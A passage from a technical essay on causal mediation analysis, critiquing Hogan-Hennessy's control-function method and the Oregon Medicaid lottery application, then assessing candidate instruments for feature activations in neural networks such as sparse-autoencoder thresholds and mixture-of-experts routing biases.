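λ₀(p) = φ(q) / (1 − p) and λ₁(p) = −φ(q) / p.

Hogan-Hennessy prints the second without the minus sign. At p = 0.5, the printed formula gives +0.80 for the less reluctant half of the population. The correct value is −0.80, since that half must have below-average latent costs. Hogan-Hennessy's slides from a June 2026 PhD defence have the same formula.

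The error doesn't change the direct effect, because the regression estimates ρ₁ with the opposite sign, which cancels the error. But using the printed formula throughout makes the indirect effect wrong, because it also reverses the sign of Γ and the complier adjustment becomes (ρ₁ + ρ₀)Γ instead of (ρ₁ − ρ₀)Γ. The simulations described below recover the correct indirect effect, which suggests that the code doesn't have this mistake.

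The printed formula for the marginal effect has a related problem. It uses λ₁(p) and λ₀(p), which are averages over everyone below or above rank p, to describe people exactly at p. If outcomes are linear in the latent cost, the marginal effect should be

β + δz + (ρ₁ − ρ₀)(q − μ).

ρ₀ and ρ₁ are fixed only if the averages of U₀ and U₁ change linearly with V, which is an additional assumption. In the proof, Hogan-Hennessy fits a straight line and states that the remainder averages zero at every value of V "by construction", but fitting a line guarantees only that the remainder is uncorrelated with V.

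For example, suppose V is standard normal and U₀ = V + V² − 1, which is correlated with V as the second assumption requires. When half the population takes up the mediator, the refusers' average U₀ equals λ₀, so ρ₀ must be 1. When 84% take it up, the average is twice λ₀, so ρ₀ must be 2. No single coefficient fits both cases. This problem does not arise when the errors are jointly normal. The semi-parametric version also avoids it because its curves are flexible.

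The second assumption is stricter than necessary. In the threshold model, people with the same treatment, instrument and controls differ in take-up only because they differ in V, so any selection must involve V. If U₀ is unrelated to V, ρ₀ is zero and the method still works.

The condition on the instrument is too weak, however. It requires that W not change the gain from the mediator, but it allows W to be related to the outcome without the mediator. The regression leaves W out of g, which is justified only if W is also unrelated to that baseline outcome. In the earlier example, the average outcome rose by 0.2 when an extra tenth of people took up the mediator. If the people with lower costs were also healthier by 0.1 for other reasons, the rise would be 0.3, and the analyst would estimate an effect of 3 when the true effect is 2.

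The relationship between reluctance and outcomes must also be the same at every value of W. This holds if W is as good as random and a single ranking determines who responds to the treatment and who responds to lower costs. Hogan-Hennessy's monotonicity assumption covers only the treatment. If the lottery leads one kind of person to see a doctor and a nearby clinic leads another kind to do so, the instrument may be uninformative about the lottery's compliers.

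Finally, Hogan-Hennessy says that effects can vary between people, but gives U₀ and U₁ each the same value with and without the treatment. This implies that people with the same controls all have the same direct effect at a given value of the mediator. In Oregon, this would be false if insurance brought more peace of mind to people who suspected they were ill. Estimating separate control terms for winners and losers could relax the restriction, but the formulas for the two effects would have to change.

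### Results on simulated data

Hogan-Hennessy tested the method on 10,000 simulated datasets of 5,000 people each. Half the people received the treatment, and everyone chose whether to take up the mediator according to a Roy model. About 38% took up the mediator, and 66% were mediator compliers. The true direct effect was 1.38 and the true indirect effect was 1.22.

| Method | Normal errors | Uniform errors |
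|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary regressions | Far from both true effects | Biased |
| Parametric control function | Centred on the true effects | Slightly but persistently biased |
| Semi-parametric control function | Centred on the true effects, with more spread than the parametric version | Centred on the true effects, with slightly more spread |

The normal errors U₀ and U₁ had a correlation of 0.5. For the second test, Hogan-Hennessy transformed them into correlated uniform errors with the same standard deviations. The parametric version then failed because it still assumed normality. Both corrections gave noticeably less precise estimates than ordinary regression, because they rely on the part of take-up that the instrument explains.

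The simulations included a valid instrument, so they show how the method performs when its main assumption is true. They can't be reproduced from the paper's equations as printed, in which the treatment raises the cost of the mediator by 3 and its benefit by only 1. That would lower take-up, but the reported results require take-up to rise.

### The Oregon health insurance lottery

Oregon reopened its Medicaid programme by lottery in 2008, and about 90,000 people applied. Hogan-Hennessy analyses 11,126 of them who answered a survey a year later. Winning the lottery raised the share who saw a healthcare provider by about 4 percentage points and the shares reporting good health and happiness by about 5 points each.

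Some of these gains may be direct. For example, winners may worry less about medical bills even if they never see a doctor. The estimates below are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets, except for the indirect share, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

| Outcome and method | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Indirect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good health, unadjusted | 5.4 (0.88) | −0.08 (0.047) | −0.015 (0.0097) |
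| Good health, parametric | 3.6 (0.96) | 1.4 (0.34) | 0.26 (0.084) |
| Good health, semi-parametric | 1.8 (1.2) | 3.5 (0.78) | 0.65 (0.20) |
| Happy, unadjusted | 4.8 (0.89) | 0.13 (0.049) | 0.027 (0.012) |
| Happy, parametric | 2.2 (0.99) | 2.1 (0.46) | 0.41 (0.13) |
| Happy, semi-parametric | 0.86 (1.2) | 4.1 (0.86) | 0.83 (0.24) |

Without a correction, almost none of the effect on health appears to pass through seeing a doctor. Hogan-Hennessy attributes this to negative selection, since people in poor health see doctors more often. With the correction, between a quarter and two thirds of the effect passes through healthcare. The range is wide because the parametric and semi-parametric versions give quite different answers from the same data and instrument.

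The semi-parametric results also imply implausibly large effects on individuals. About 4.2% of people saw a provider only because of the lottery. For the indirect effect on health to be 3.5 points, a visit must have raised these people's chance of reporting good health by about 83 points. For happiness, the figure is 98 points, so nearly everyone in this group would have to go from unhappy to happy because of the visit. The parametric version implies 33 points for health and 50 for happiness, which are still large effects for seeing a provider at least once in a year.

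Sampling error could explain part of this, but the instrument is a more serious concern. Hogan-Hennessy uses the type of place where a person usually gets healthcare. Compared with users of private clinics, people who usually went to emergency rooms were 12.6 points less likely to have seen a provider in the past year, and users of urgent care centres were 20 points less likely. The instrument clearly predicts take-up, with an F statistic of 124. (A common rule of thumb treats values below 10 as weak.)

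However, people who rely on emergency rooms may also be poorer or less healthy for reasons unrelated to how often they see a doctor. If so, the method would attribute some of their worse health to fewer visits and overstate the benefit of healthcare. The paper's printed condition on the instrument allows these differences, but the regression does not.

It is also unclear how the instrument reflects costs. The 2025 paper argues that private clinics are more expensive for uninsured people, while emergency rooms rarely pursue unpaid bills. Emergency room users would then face lower costs, yet they saw providers less often. The 2026 slides argue instead that emergency rooms cost more than a local doctor. They also state that applicants reported their usual place of care before the lottery, so winning can't have changed it. Hogan-Hennessy acknowledges that the instrument is not ideal.

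The figures may still change. In June 2026, the economics research index RePEc listed the October 2025 revision as the latest version of the paper in its *Senan Hogan-Hennessy* record. But the slides from that month put the lottery's effect on well-being at 8 points, up from 5. In the slides, people who saw a provider were 2.5 points less likely to report well-being, but 2.8 points more likely after controlling for their initial health. This reversal is good evidence of negative selection. Even so, controlling for initial health without the instrument doesn't produce a large indirect effect, since multiplying 2.8 points by the 4-point rise in visits gives only about 0.1 points.

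### Other methods that use instruments

The simplest alternative is to use the treatment itself as the instrument for the mediator. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* describes a 2008 proposal by Sobel to do this. The approach doesn't require ignorability of the mediator, but it assumes that the treatment has no direct effect on anyone, and researchers often want to find out whether it does. In Oregon, this approach would attribute to doctors any relief that people felt simply because they had insurance.

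Researchers can also test that assumption. Kwon and Roth (2026), whom Hogan-Hennessy lists among the alternatives, test whether a mediator accounts for the whole effect of a treatment. If it does, the treatment can't change the outcome of anyone whose mediator stays the same. One of their applications is an experiment that told men in Saudi Arabia how open other men were to women working outside the home. Rejecting full mediation shows that the treatment also affects the outcome by some other route, but doesn't by itself measure the indirect effect.

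Frölich and Huber (2014), in *Direct and Indirect Treatment Effects*, use separate instruments for the treatment and the mediator, which allows for selection into both. Selection into treatment matters if people don't comply with their assigned treatment. The results apply to people whose treatment responds to its instrument. If the treatment is random and everyone complies, as in Hogan-Hennessy's setting, the results apply to the whole population and only the mediator needs an instrument.

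One of their examples is Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young people in the United States. They ask how much of its effect on women's earnings comes from working longer hours. Random assignment to the programme is the instrument for participation, and the number of young children in the household is the instrument for hours worked. In a second example, they ask how much of education's effect on health passes through income, using school-leaving laws and windfalls such as lottery wins.

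Frölich and Huber offer two approaches. One derives a control function by assuming that the mediator is monotonic in an unobserved trait. The other assumes that the mediator is monotonic in its instrument. Data can contradict that assumption, but this approach can't recover all of the effects.

The control function is more informative for a graded mediator than for an on/off one. If hours worked always increase with a person's unobserved willingness to work, and the treatment and instrument are as good as random, the analyst can infer a person's rank in willingness from their rank in hours among otherwise similar people. The analyst can then compare people of equal willingness rank who work different hours because of the instrument. With an on/off mediator, the analyst learns only which side of the threshold a person is on, and has to rely on the shape of the control functions to infer the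 rest.

Frölich and Huber also review methods that need only one instrument:

- An instrument that forces the mediator to a chosen value works as well as setting the mediator directly, but is rare outside clinical trials.
- Joffe and colleagues (2008) use a single instrument for both the treatment and the mediator, in linear models with further assumptions.
- Yamamoto (2013) uses an instrument for the treatment alone. In return, the mediator must be as good as random among people who respond to treatment assignment in the same way.

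Rudolph, Williams and Díaz (2021), in *Causal mediation with instrumental variables*, cover the case of one instrument for the treatment and the case of two instruments, which may be related to each other. They estimate interventional effects among compliers, so Miles's objection to measures based on random draws also applies to these effects.

Hogan-Hennessy's method therefore suits studies with a random treatment and an on/off mediator that has its own instrument, when the researcher wants to allow for a direct effect.

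### Objections to Heckman-type corrections

James Heckman developed control functions in the 1970s to correct for sample selection. A common criticism is that their estimates depend too much on assumptions about how unobserved variables are distributed. *On Heckits, LATE, and Numerical Equivalence* (Kline and Walters, 2017) responds by comparing control functions with the standard instrumental variables estimator.

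The standard estimator measures the local average treatment effect, which is the mediator's average effect on people whose mediator the instrument changes. Kline and Walters prove that a broad family of control functions, including Heckman's normal version, gives exactly the same estimate of that effect, so the normality assumption doesn't alter it. They conclude that when the two approaches disagree, it is usually because researchers are estimating effects for different groups of people.

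This defence doesn't fully apply to mediation. The standard estimator would measure the effect of seeing a doctor on people whose choice depends on where they usually get care. Calculating the indirect effect requires the effect on people whose choice depends on the lottery. Hogan-Hennessy acknowledges that moving from one group's effect to the other's makes the assumed distribution important again.

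How much the assumed shape of the control functions matters depends on the range of propensity scores that the instrument produces. An ideal instrument would move the propensity score from 0 to 1 for both treated and untreated people, so the analyst could estimate the control functions from the data at every rank. With a weaker instrument, the analyst has to assume a shape wherever there are no data.

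With a yes/no instrument and no other controls, the control function can't be very flexible. People who refuse the mediator have four average outcomes, one for each combination of treatment and instrument. Estimating the intercept and the direct effect uses up two of these, which leaves only enough information to fit a simple curve.

Some researchers leave out the instrument and rely on normality alone. Without controls, the coefficients then can't be estimated, because there are six of them and only four averages, one for each combination of Z and D. Adding controls can make estimation possible, but often only barely. As the probit's predicted index rises from −1 to 1 (take-up of 16% to 84%), λ₀ rises from 0.29 to 1.53, and a straight line between those points is off by only about 0.11 in the middle. It may therefore be hard to distinguish the control term from the ordinary linear effect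 of the controls, and small departures from normality can change the answer considerably.

Kline and Walters recommend a check for when the two approaches don't automatically agree. The researcher uses the full model to estimate the effect on people the instrument moves, then compares it with the standard estimate. A large difference is a reason not to use the model for any other group. Agreement is less informative, because both estimates use the same instrument and would share any bias from a direct link between the instrument and the outcome.

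## Finding a cost of activation to use as an instrument

In the Oregon study, the instrument was the type of place where a person usually got healthcare. The equivalent for a network would make a feature easier or harder to activate for reasons that have nothing to do with the prompt. It has to meet three requirements, which Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, set out for experiments on brain cells:

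- **Relevance:** The instrument changes whether the feature activates.
- **Independence:** The instrument and the output share no causes. Almost everything that affects a network's output comes from its input, so the instrument has to be unrelated to the input.
- **Exclusion:** The instrument affects the output only by changing whether the feature activates.

*Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) explains that statisticians approached such problems starting with cases where chance decides, such as a random draw that determines which plot of land gets which fertiliser, while economists started with cases where people choose. In Roy's original example, people take up hunting or fishing depending on which they do better. A network's feature has no preferences, and once the input is fixed, its activation usually involves no chance either. The random variation therefore has to come from somewhere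 other than the input.

Instruments are easier to check in a network than in the Oregon example. Imbens stresses that judging the assumptions behind an instrument takes subtle knowledge of the subject, and nobody can list every way in which emergency room users differ from other people. A network's equations are exact, so an analyst who has them can trace every route from a candidate instrument to the output.

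Rewording the prompt easily shifts a feature's activation, but it violates both independence and exclusion because the wording is part of the input and every other feature also responds to it. Moving the feature's threshold is more promising. Asiaee distinguishes a hard intervention, such as setting a neuron to zero, from a soft one, which changes the rule that computes the neuron's value. A threshold shift is soft because the input still helps determine whether the feature activates.

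Anyone who can shift a feature's threshold can usually set the feature directly, which makes a selection correction unnecessary. So an instrument is mainly useful if the model already contains a source of random variation, or if someone varied a threshold in the past and logged the values.

### Published attempts

No published study appears to have used an instrument to estimate a feature's effect on a trained model's output. A likely reason is that, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out, researchers can measure and manipulate the smallest parts of a network with "perfect precision and accuracy", which they can't do with brains or economies.

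The closest attempt comes from Luo (2026), in *OrthoFormer*, which builds a control function into a transformer. The aim is to learn how a hidden state h (the network's activations at one position in a sequence) depends on the previous one when an unobserved factor U affects both:

hₜ = w·hₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where εₜ includes Uₜ, and Uₜ = ρUₜ₋₁ + noise.

An ordinary regression of hₜ on hₜ₋₁ overestimates w because U persists over time. Luo uses an older hidden state, hₜ₋ₖ, as the instrument for hₜ₋₁. One part of the network predicts hₜ₋₁ from the instrument, and another uses the prediction error as a control term. The instrument isn't fully independent of U, but the dependence shrinks in proportion to ρᵏ as k grows.

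Luo states that the instrument always gives less bias than ordinary regression if k is at least 2. This doesn't follow from the model. With a lag of 2, the algebra gives

instrument's bias = regression's bias × ρ / (w + regression's bias).

The instrument therefore helps only if the regression estimate, which is w plus bias, is larger than ρ. If w is 0.3, ρ is 0.9 and the regression estimate is 0.4, the instrument gives 0.525, which is further from w. A longer lag doesn't solve this, because when ρ is larger than w, the instrument's estimate approaches ρ as the lag grows. The instrument's link to U shrinks, but so does its link to hₜ₋₁, and the bias depends on the ratio of the two.

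All the experiments use one synthetic process, and Luo names real data as the most important next step. Luo also found a risk in training a control function inside a network. When the two parts trained together without a barrier between them, predictions improved but the causal estimate became invalid.

Earlier hidden states would be poor instruments for a feature in an ordinary language model. Attention carries information from them to later tokens, so they can affect the output without going through the feature.

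*APEX* (2026) adds random noise, independent of the input, after each activation and records how the output varies. But the noise directly changes the features' values throughout the network, so it can't isolate the effect of one feature switching on.

### Moving a threshold

Consider a neuron with the ReLU function and a threshold θ. If a is the weighted sum that the neuron receives, its value is

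M = max(0, a − θ),

and D = 1 when a is above θ. Raising θ by a small random amount is relevant and independent of the input. But it also lowers M on every input where the neuron stays active, so it fails exclusion.

For example, suppose the output rises by β for each unit of M. Raising θ by a small amount s lowers the output by βs on inputs that stay active, which are a share Pr(D = 1) of the total. It switches off a much smaller share, about s·f(θ), where f is the density of a. An analyst who divides the change in output by the change in activation gets

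β·Pr(D = 1) / f(θ).

If a is standard normal, θ is 1 and β is 1, the analyst would report an effect of 0.66. Almost all of this comes from inputs whose D never changed. The true effect at the margin is zero, because the neuron's output is close to zero on an input that only just activates it.

A larger edit doesn't always have a larger effect. Guo and colleagues report that, in the Turkish example, switching off the top-ranked latent changed the activations four times as much as switching off the 23rd, yet it had less effect on the answer. But if the later layers are continuous, an edit's effect must shrink to zero as the edit does.

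If the analyst treats the graded value M as the mediator, the shift in θ is a valid instrument because it affects the output only through M. Dividing the change in output by the average change in M recovers β. But this estimates the effect of a slightly stronger activation and gives no information about selection into being active.

A unit whose value jumps at the threshold avoids the problem. The JumpReLU function outputs a if a is above θ, and zero otherwise. If θ is lowered slightly, the unit switches on for inputs where a was just below the threshold, and its output there rises from zero to about θ. Its output on every other input is unchanged, so the shift satisfies exclusion for the on/off mediator. The marginal effect is the effect of the unit's weakest activations, which may differ from the effect of strong ones.

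### Sparse codes and the price of a latent

In one simple kind of sparse code, a latent activates when its benefit exceeds its cost, much as people do in the Roy model. Let h be a list of activations and v₁, v₂, … the dictionary's directions. Assume the directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and all are at right angles to one another. The code chooses values f₁, f₂, … to minimise

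½‖h − Σfᵢvᵢ‖² + κ × (number of latents that aren't zero).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and κ is the penalty for each active latent. Let aᵢ = vᵢ·h be the projection of h onto direction i.

1. Because the directions are orthonormal, the error equals ½Σ(aᵢ − fᵢ)² plus a part that no choice of values can change. Each latent therefore has its own separate problem.
2. Leaving latent i off costs ½aᵢ², the error from ignoring that direction.
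3. If latent i is on, its best value is aᵢ, which removes that error and costs κ.
4. The latent should therefore activate when ½aᵢ² is greater than κ.

The benefit of activating a latent is a better reconstruction of h, measured as half the squared projection, and the cost is κ. A small change in κ affects only latents near the cut-off, where the size of the projection is √(2κ). Active latents keep the value aᵢ whatever κ is, so κ satisfies the exclusion restriction. If the code allows only positive values, as in sparse autoencoders, the projection must also be positive for the latent to activate. A better reconstruction of h isn't the same as a change in the network's output.

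Many sparse autoencoders penalise the total size of the latents instead of their number. With a penalty of κ|fᵢ|, the best positive value is

fᵢ = max(0, aᵢ − κ).

This is a ReLU with threshold κ. Raising the penalty now switches some active latents off and shrinks the others, so this version has the same leak as the ReLU threshold.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of autoencoder in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. For Pythia-70M, a small language model, they trained autoencoders with ReLU and an absolute-value penalty. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, they used existing autoencoders with JumpReLU, which, unlike the first kind, has a threshold that leaves active values unchanged.

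Neither kind has an orthonormal dictionary. The Pythia autoencoders have 64 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, and the Gemma ones have 8 times as many, so the directions must overlap. When directions overlap, switching off one latent changes the best values of others. Suppose h = 2v₁ + 3v₂ and the overlap v₁·v₂ is 0.5. If latent 1 switches off, the best value for latent 2 rises from 3 to 4, because latent 2 now covers part of the missing direction. Raising the cost of activating latent 1 could then affect the output through latent 2.

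A trained autoencoder doesn't solve this minimisation on each input. Its encoder computes each latent from its own weighted sum, so moving one latent's threshold leaves the other latents in the same pass unchanged. The penalty acts only during training, so changing it would mean training a new autoencoder with a different dictionary. The usable instrument is therefore a latent's threshold in an autoencoder that is already trained.

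### Connecting the autoencoder to the network

An autoencoder usually only reads the network's activations. Moving its threshold then changes the researcher's label for an input from "active" to "inactive" but does not affect the network's output.

The threshold matters only if the experimenter feeds the reconstruction back into the network. Marks and colleagues write each activation as a reconstruction plus an error, h = ĥ + e, and treat both as part of the network's computation. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the models.

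The experimenter must therefore keep e, and must save it before moving the threshold. If the program recalculates the error afterwards, it will add back exactly what the new threshold removed:

ĥ′ + (h − ĥ′) = h.

With the saved error, switching off latent i gives h − fᵢvᵢ, the same result as ablating the latent directly. Setting the threshold at random is therefore a way of choosing which inputs to ablate, and it could produce data for testing a selection correction.

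### A bias that affects only routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, the thresholds are part of the network itself, because only the K experts with the highest router scores process each token. Training tends to send too many tokens to a few popular experts. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, correct this by adding a bias bᵢ to each expert's score. The expert's weight in the layer's output is

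gᵢ = sᵢ if sᵢ + bᵢ is among the K highest, and gᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The bias helps decide whether expert i runs, but the layer still weights that expert's output by the original score sᵢ. If changing the bias doesn't change which experts are selected for a token, the layer's output for that token stays exactly the same. Economists can rarely separate the cost of taking something up from its effect this cleanly.

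The bias is clearly relevant. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the busiest expert's load averaged 4% above an equal share when the bias was used, compared with 72% under the usual alternative, an extra training penalty for uneven loads.

The bias can also be too strong for its original purpose. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes a test with 96 experts, only one of which runs per token. In the lower layers, the bias outweighed the router's scores. After 2,000 training steps, one expert received no tokens, while another received almost half of them. A random bias of that strength would effectively assign the expert directly, whatever the router's scores.

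The bias that a model learns doesn't provide independent variation. In a finished model, it is one fixed number per expert, so it can't explain why the expert ran on one token and not on another. During training it does vary, because after each batch the training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a fixed step and raises the bias of underloaded ones. Wang and colleagues base these changes only on earlier batches, because the load from the current text would reveal information about tokens that the model has yet to predict. So if the batches come in random order, the bias is unrelated to the current text. But the weights also change after each batch, so comparing two values of the bias means comparing two different networks.

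An experimenter can solve this by freezing the network and adding a small random number to bᵢ. Drawing the number separately for each prompt makes it independent of the prompt.

DeepSeek used the method in DeepSeek-V3, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still treats it as an established way to balance loads. DeepSeek-V3 also has a very weak penalty for uneven loads within a single text, as the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. That penalty acts on the weights during training, so it doesn't affect an experiment on the frozen model.

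### Top-k routing displaces another expert

The number of active experts, K, is fixed, so selecting one more expert displaces another. If K is 2, for example, adding 0.08 to expert C's bias can bring C into the selected pair and remove one of the experts already there. DeepSeek-V3 makes one change to the original method, dividing each selected score by the sum of the selected scores so that the weights add up to 1.

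| Expert | Score | Score plus added bias | Original weights, before → after | DeepSeek-V3 weights, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 → 0 | 0.48 → 0 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0 → 0.50 | 0 → 0.45 |

In the original method, the layer gains C's output and loses B's, so the bias measures the effect of running C instead of B, not the effect of running C instead of nothing. If B and C do similar work, the measured effect may be close to zero even though C matters a great deal.

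One solution is to redefine the mediator as running C instead of the expert it displaces. Raising C's bias then satisfies exclusion within that layer for that token. But the displaced expert varies by token, so the average effect combines the effects of many different swaps.

In the DeepSeek-V3 version, the swap also raises the weight of expert A, which runs in both cases, from 0.52 to 0.55. The real model selects eight experts, so a swap changes the weights of the seven that stay. The redefined mediator has to include these weight changes. DeepSeek-V3 also has shared experts that process every token, so a routing bias can't serve as an instrument for them.

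A bias that applies to the whole prompt can also change which experts process earlier tokens, and attention carries the results to later tokens. If D records whether expert C processed the last token, the bias can then affect the output without changing D. Adding the random number at only one token position prevents this.

### Noise, full experts and placement

Some routers have randomness of their own. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, add noise to each expert's score to help balance the loads:

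Hᵢ = scoreᵢ + (standard normal draw) × (scale that depends on the input).

The router keeps the k highest values of H and uses the softmax function to turn them into positive weights that add up to 1. The noise is relevant because it can affect which experts the router selects. The scaled noise depends on the input, since some inputs get more of it, but an analyst can use the standard normal draw, before scaling, as the instrument.

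Exclusion fails because the noise also enters the softmax, so a high draw gives an expert a larger weight even if it would have run anyway. The designer could fix this by selecting experts with the noisy scores and weighting them with the original scores. The noise would then be a random bias that affects only selection. An analyst with logs from such a model would also need a record of the draws. DeepSeek-V3's routing equations contain no noise.

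Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can process. In these designs, other prompts in the batch can fill an expert, so it processes no further tokens. Filling an expert this way has an advantage over a routing bias if no other expert replaces it.

Independence is doubtful, though, because earlier tokens in the same prompt can fill the expert, and a system may group similar prompts together. Exclusion is also doubtful, because a batch that fills one expert may fill others that the token is routed to. An analyst would have to randomise which prompts share a batch and account for every skipped expert. This candidate instrument isn't available in DeepSeek-V3, which drops no tokens during training or inference.

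In a related design called Expert Choice, each expert picks its tokens, so later tokens in a text can affect which experts process earlier ones. Wang and colleagues calculate that in a model with 9 such layers and 16 experts, of which 2 run per token on average, routing could reveal more than 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token. Variation in routing that comes from the same text is therefore far from independent of the input.

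DeepSeek-V3's training system has a rough equivalent of living near a clinic. It spreads the experts over several machines and sends each token to at most four machines, choosing those whose best experts score highest for that token. An expert can therefore miss a token because it shares a machine with experts that score poorly. But the other experts' scores also depend on the token, so independence fails. Randomly moving experts between machines would restore independence, but it would also change which other experts the token could reach.

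### Instruments and thresholds in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have a better reason to use instruments, because they often can't control one neuron at a time. Optogenetics makes neurons respond to light, but a flash usually activates many of them. If a downstream neuron then fires, any of the stimulated neurons could have caused it.

Lepperød and colleagues use the refractory period, a few milliseconds after firing when a neuron can't fire again. Let W = 1 if the upstream neuron fired just before the flash, D = 1 if it fires in response to the flash, and Y = 1 if the downstream neuron fires just afterwards. The estimated effect is

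(E[Y given W = 0] − E[Y given W = 1]) / (E[D given W = 0] − E[D given W = 1]).

The refractory period is relevant because it blocks the response. The timing of individual spikes is hard to predict, so it may be close to random. But it isn't completely independent, because the general state of the brain affects both the earlier spike and the downstream neuron. To reduce this problem, the difference-in-differences method subtracts the difference that already existed one time window earlier.

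In a simulated network of three neurons, light stimulated A and B, but only B drove C. Regression and a standard correlation method both wrongly found that A also drove C. Using the instrument alone gave a slight negative bias for A, while the combined method gave the right answer for both neurons. In larger simulated networks, the combined method was generally more accurate than the alternatives for connections that excite the downstream neuron. For connections that inhibit it, regression with the same before-and-after correction did better.

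The method needed about a million flashes to converge, which is about 14 hours of stimulation at an average of one flash every 50 milliseconds. There were no suitable recordings from real brains to check the results against. Lepperød and colleagues suggest engineering cells that fall silent at random times, which would be a much better instrument. A random routing bias could have a similar effect on an expert.

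*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* applies the same idea to a simulated fly brain, using the light itself as the instrument. Regression gave biased estimates. The instrument's estimates approached the true connections, but very slowly, because each neuron could affect a huge number of others. Using the known wiring diagram as a starting assumption made the method orders of magnitude more efficient. This suggests that an instrument for a network's feature could also need a lot of data, even if it is valid.

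Lansdell and Kording (2023), in *Neural spiking for causal inference and learning*, avoid the need for an outside source of randomness. They compare moments when a neuron barely fires with moments when it almost fires. The rest of the brain should be in nearly the same state in both cases, so a sudden difference in the outcome must come from the spike. If a is the strongest input that the neuron receives during a short period, θ is its threshold and Δ is a small window, the estimate is

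E[Y given θ ≤ a < θ + Δ] − E[Y given θ − Δ < a < θ].

Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that a varies continuously and that, apart from the effect of the spike, the average outcome changes smoothly with a. Here Y is a reward that depends on the network's output, and the confounding comes from noise that the neurons share.

In simulations with two neurons, a wide window around the threshold gave the same biased estimate as simply comparing firing with not firing. A narrow window removed most of the bias but made the estimates noisier. Fitting a straight line on each side of the threshold allowed wider windows without serious bias. In larger networks, the simple comparison was more accurate than the threshold method when the neurons shared little noise. As the shared noise increased, the error of the simple comparison grew over three orders of magnitude, while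 that of the threshold method stayed roughly constant until the correlation reached 0.99.

The design is attractive for mixture-of-experts models because the router has a real cut-off. Shazeer and colleagues worried that their gating function had "some theoretically scary discontinuities", but this method requires a discontinuity. An analyst with logged router scores could compare tokens for which an expert barely made the top K with tokens for which it narrowly missed, without randomising anything. The comparison would still estimate the effect of swapping one expert for another, and only for tokens where the two experts' router scores were nearly equal.

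The same comparison wouldn't work for a sparse autoencoder that only reads activations. A JumpReLU latent jumps at its threshold, but the network never receives that jump, so the network's output should change smoothly there. The estimate would be close to zero however important the latent's direction was. It would also be zero for an ordinary ReLU neuron, since the neuron's value doesn't jump.

Among the candidates inside current language models, a random addition to a selection-only routing bias comes closest to meeting all three requirements.

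| Candidate | Changes activation? | Independent of the input? | Affects the output only through activation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | Yes | No | No |
| Older hidden state | Yes, but less at longer lags | Only approximately in Luo's model; no in a language model | No, later tokens can read it directly |
| Random shift in a ReLU threshold | Yes | Yes | No for on/off D; yes for graded M |
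| Random shift in a jump threshold inside the network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Price per active latent, orthonormal code | Yes, if the network uses the code | Yes, if randomised | Yes |
| Absolute-value penalty, orthonormal code | Yes, if the network uses the code | Yes, if randomised | No, it shrinks active values |
| Random shift in a JumpReLU autoencoder's threshold | Only if the reconstruction goes back in with the saved error | Yes | Yes |
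| Routing bias learned in training | Yes | Fixed after training; changes together with the weights before that | No across training steps |
| Random addition to a selection-only routing bias | Yes | Yes | Only for a swap of experts, with the addition at one token position |
| Noisy top-k gating | Yes | Yes, for the standard normal draw | No, the noise also changes the weights |
| Expert already full | Only in models that drop tokens | Only if other prompts fill it and batches are random | Doubtful, other experts may be full too |
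| Placement of experts on machines | Yes, where routing limits the number of machines | Only if someone randomises the placement | No, it changes access to other experts |
| Refractory period of a brain cell | Yes | Approximately | Plausible, after correcting for the brain's earlier state |

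## The remaining assumptions, checked against how networks compute

Hogan-Hennessy's correction requires monotonicity and selection on benefits as well as an instrument. Applying it to a network also assumes that one feature's effect can be separated from another's, that results for one group of inputs apply to another, and that the network stays the same when the cost of activation changes. An analyst with access to the network can test most of these assumptions directly.

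### Monotonicity and how to count defiers

A unit with a threshold satisfies monotonicity by construction if only the threshold moves. Lowering the threshold θ doesn't change the unit's weighted sum a (its pre-activation) for a given input, so it can turn the unit on but never off. This is the latent-cost model from econometrics, with −a as the cost. The one exception is when θ moves at every token position, because a change at an early token can then alter a at later ones through attention and may turn the unit off there.

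However, the assumption concerns the treatment, and a different prompt changes a itself. A request is a defier if a(0) is above θ and a(1) isn't. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, describes a problem called feature absorption that could produce defiers. Because a pig is always a mammal, an autoencoder can use fewer active latents by learning one latent for pigs and another for "mammals except pigs". Changing "dog" to "pig" in a prompt would then turn off the second latent.

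Counting defiers takes two runs per request. The method follows from the definitions and doesn't come from a published study. With invented numbers for 1,000 requests to the chatbot:

| | Latent on with the weapon | Latent off with the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Latent on without the weapon | 150 | 50 |
| Latent off without the weapon | 200 | 600 |

There are 200 compliers and 50 defiers. If the latent adds 3 to the refusal score of compliers and 1 to that of defiers, the indirect effect is 0.20 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.55. If each request were logged in only one version, we would see activity rise from 20% to 35%, just as we would with 150 compliers and no defiers. An analyst who assumed there were no defiers would get 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, even with the right effect for compliers.

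The count applies to one threshold. A request with a(0) = 1.2 and a(1) = 0.9 is a defier if θ is 1 but not if θ is 0.5. Ruling out defiers at every threshold requires a(1) to be at least as large as a(0) on every request, and we can check this with the same two runs. If 1,000 randomly sampled requests include no defiers, the true share of defiers is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

### Do features activate where they help?

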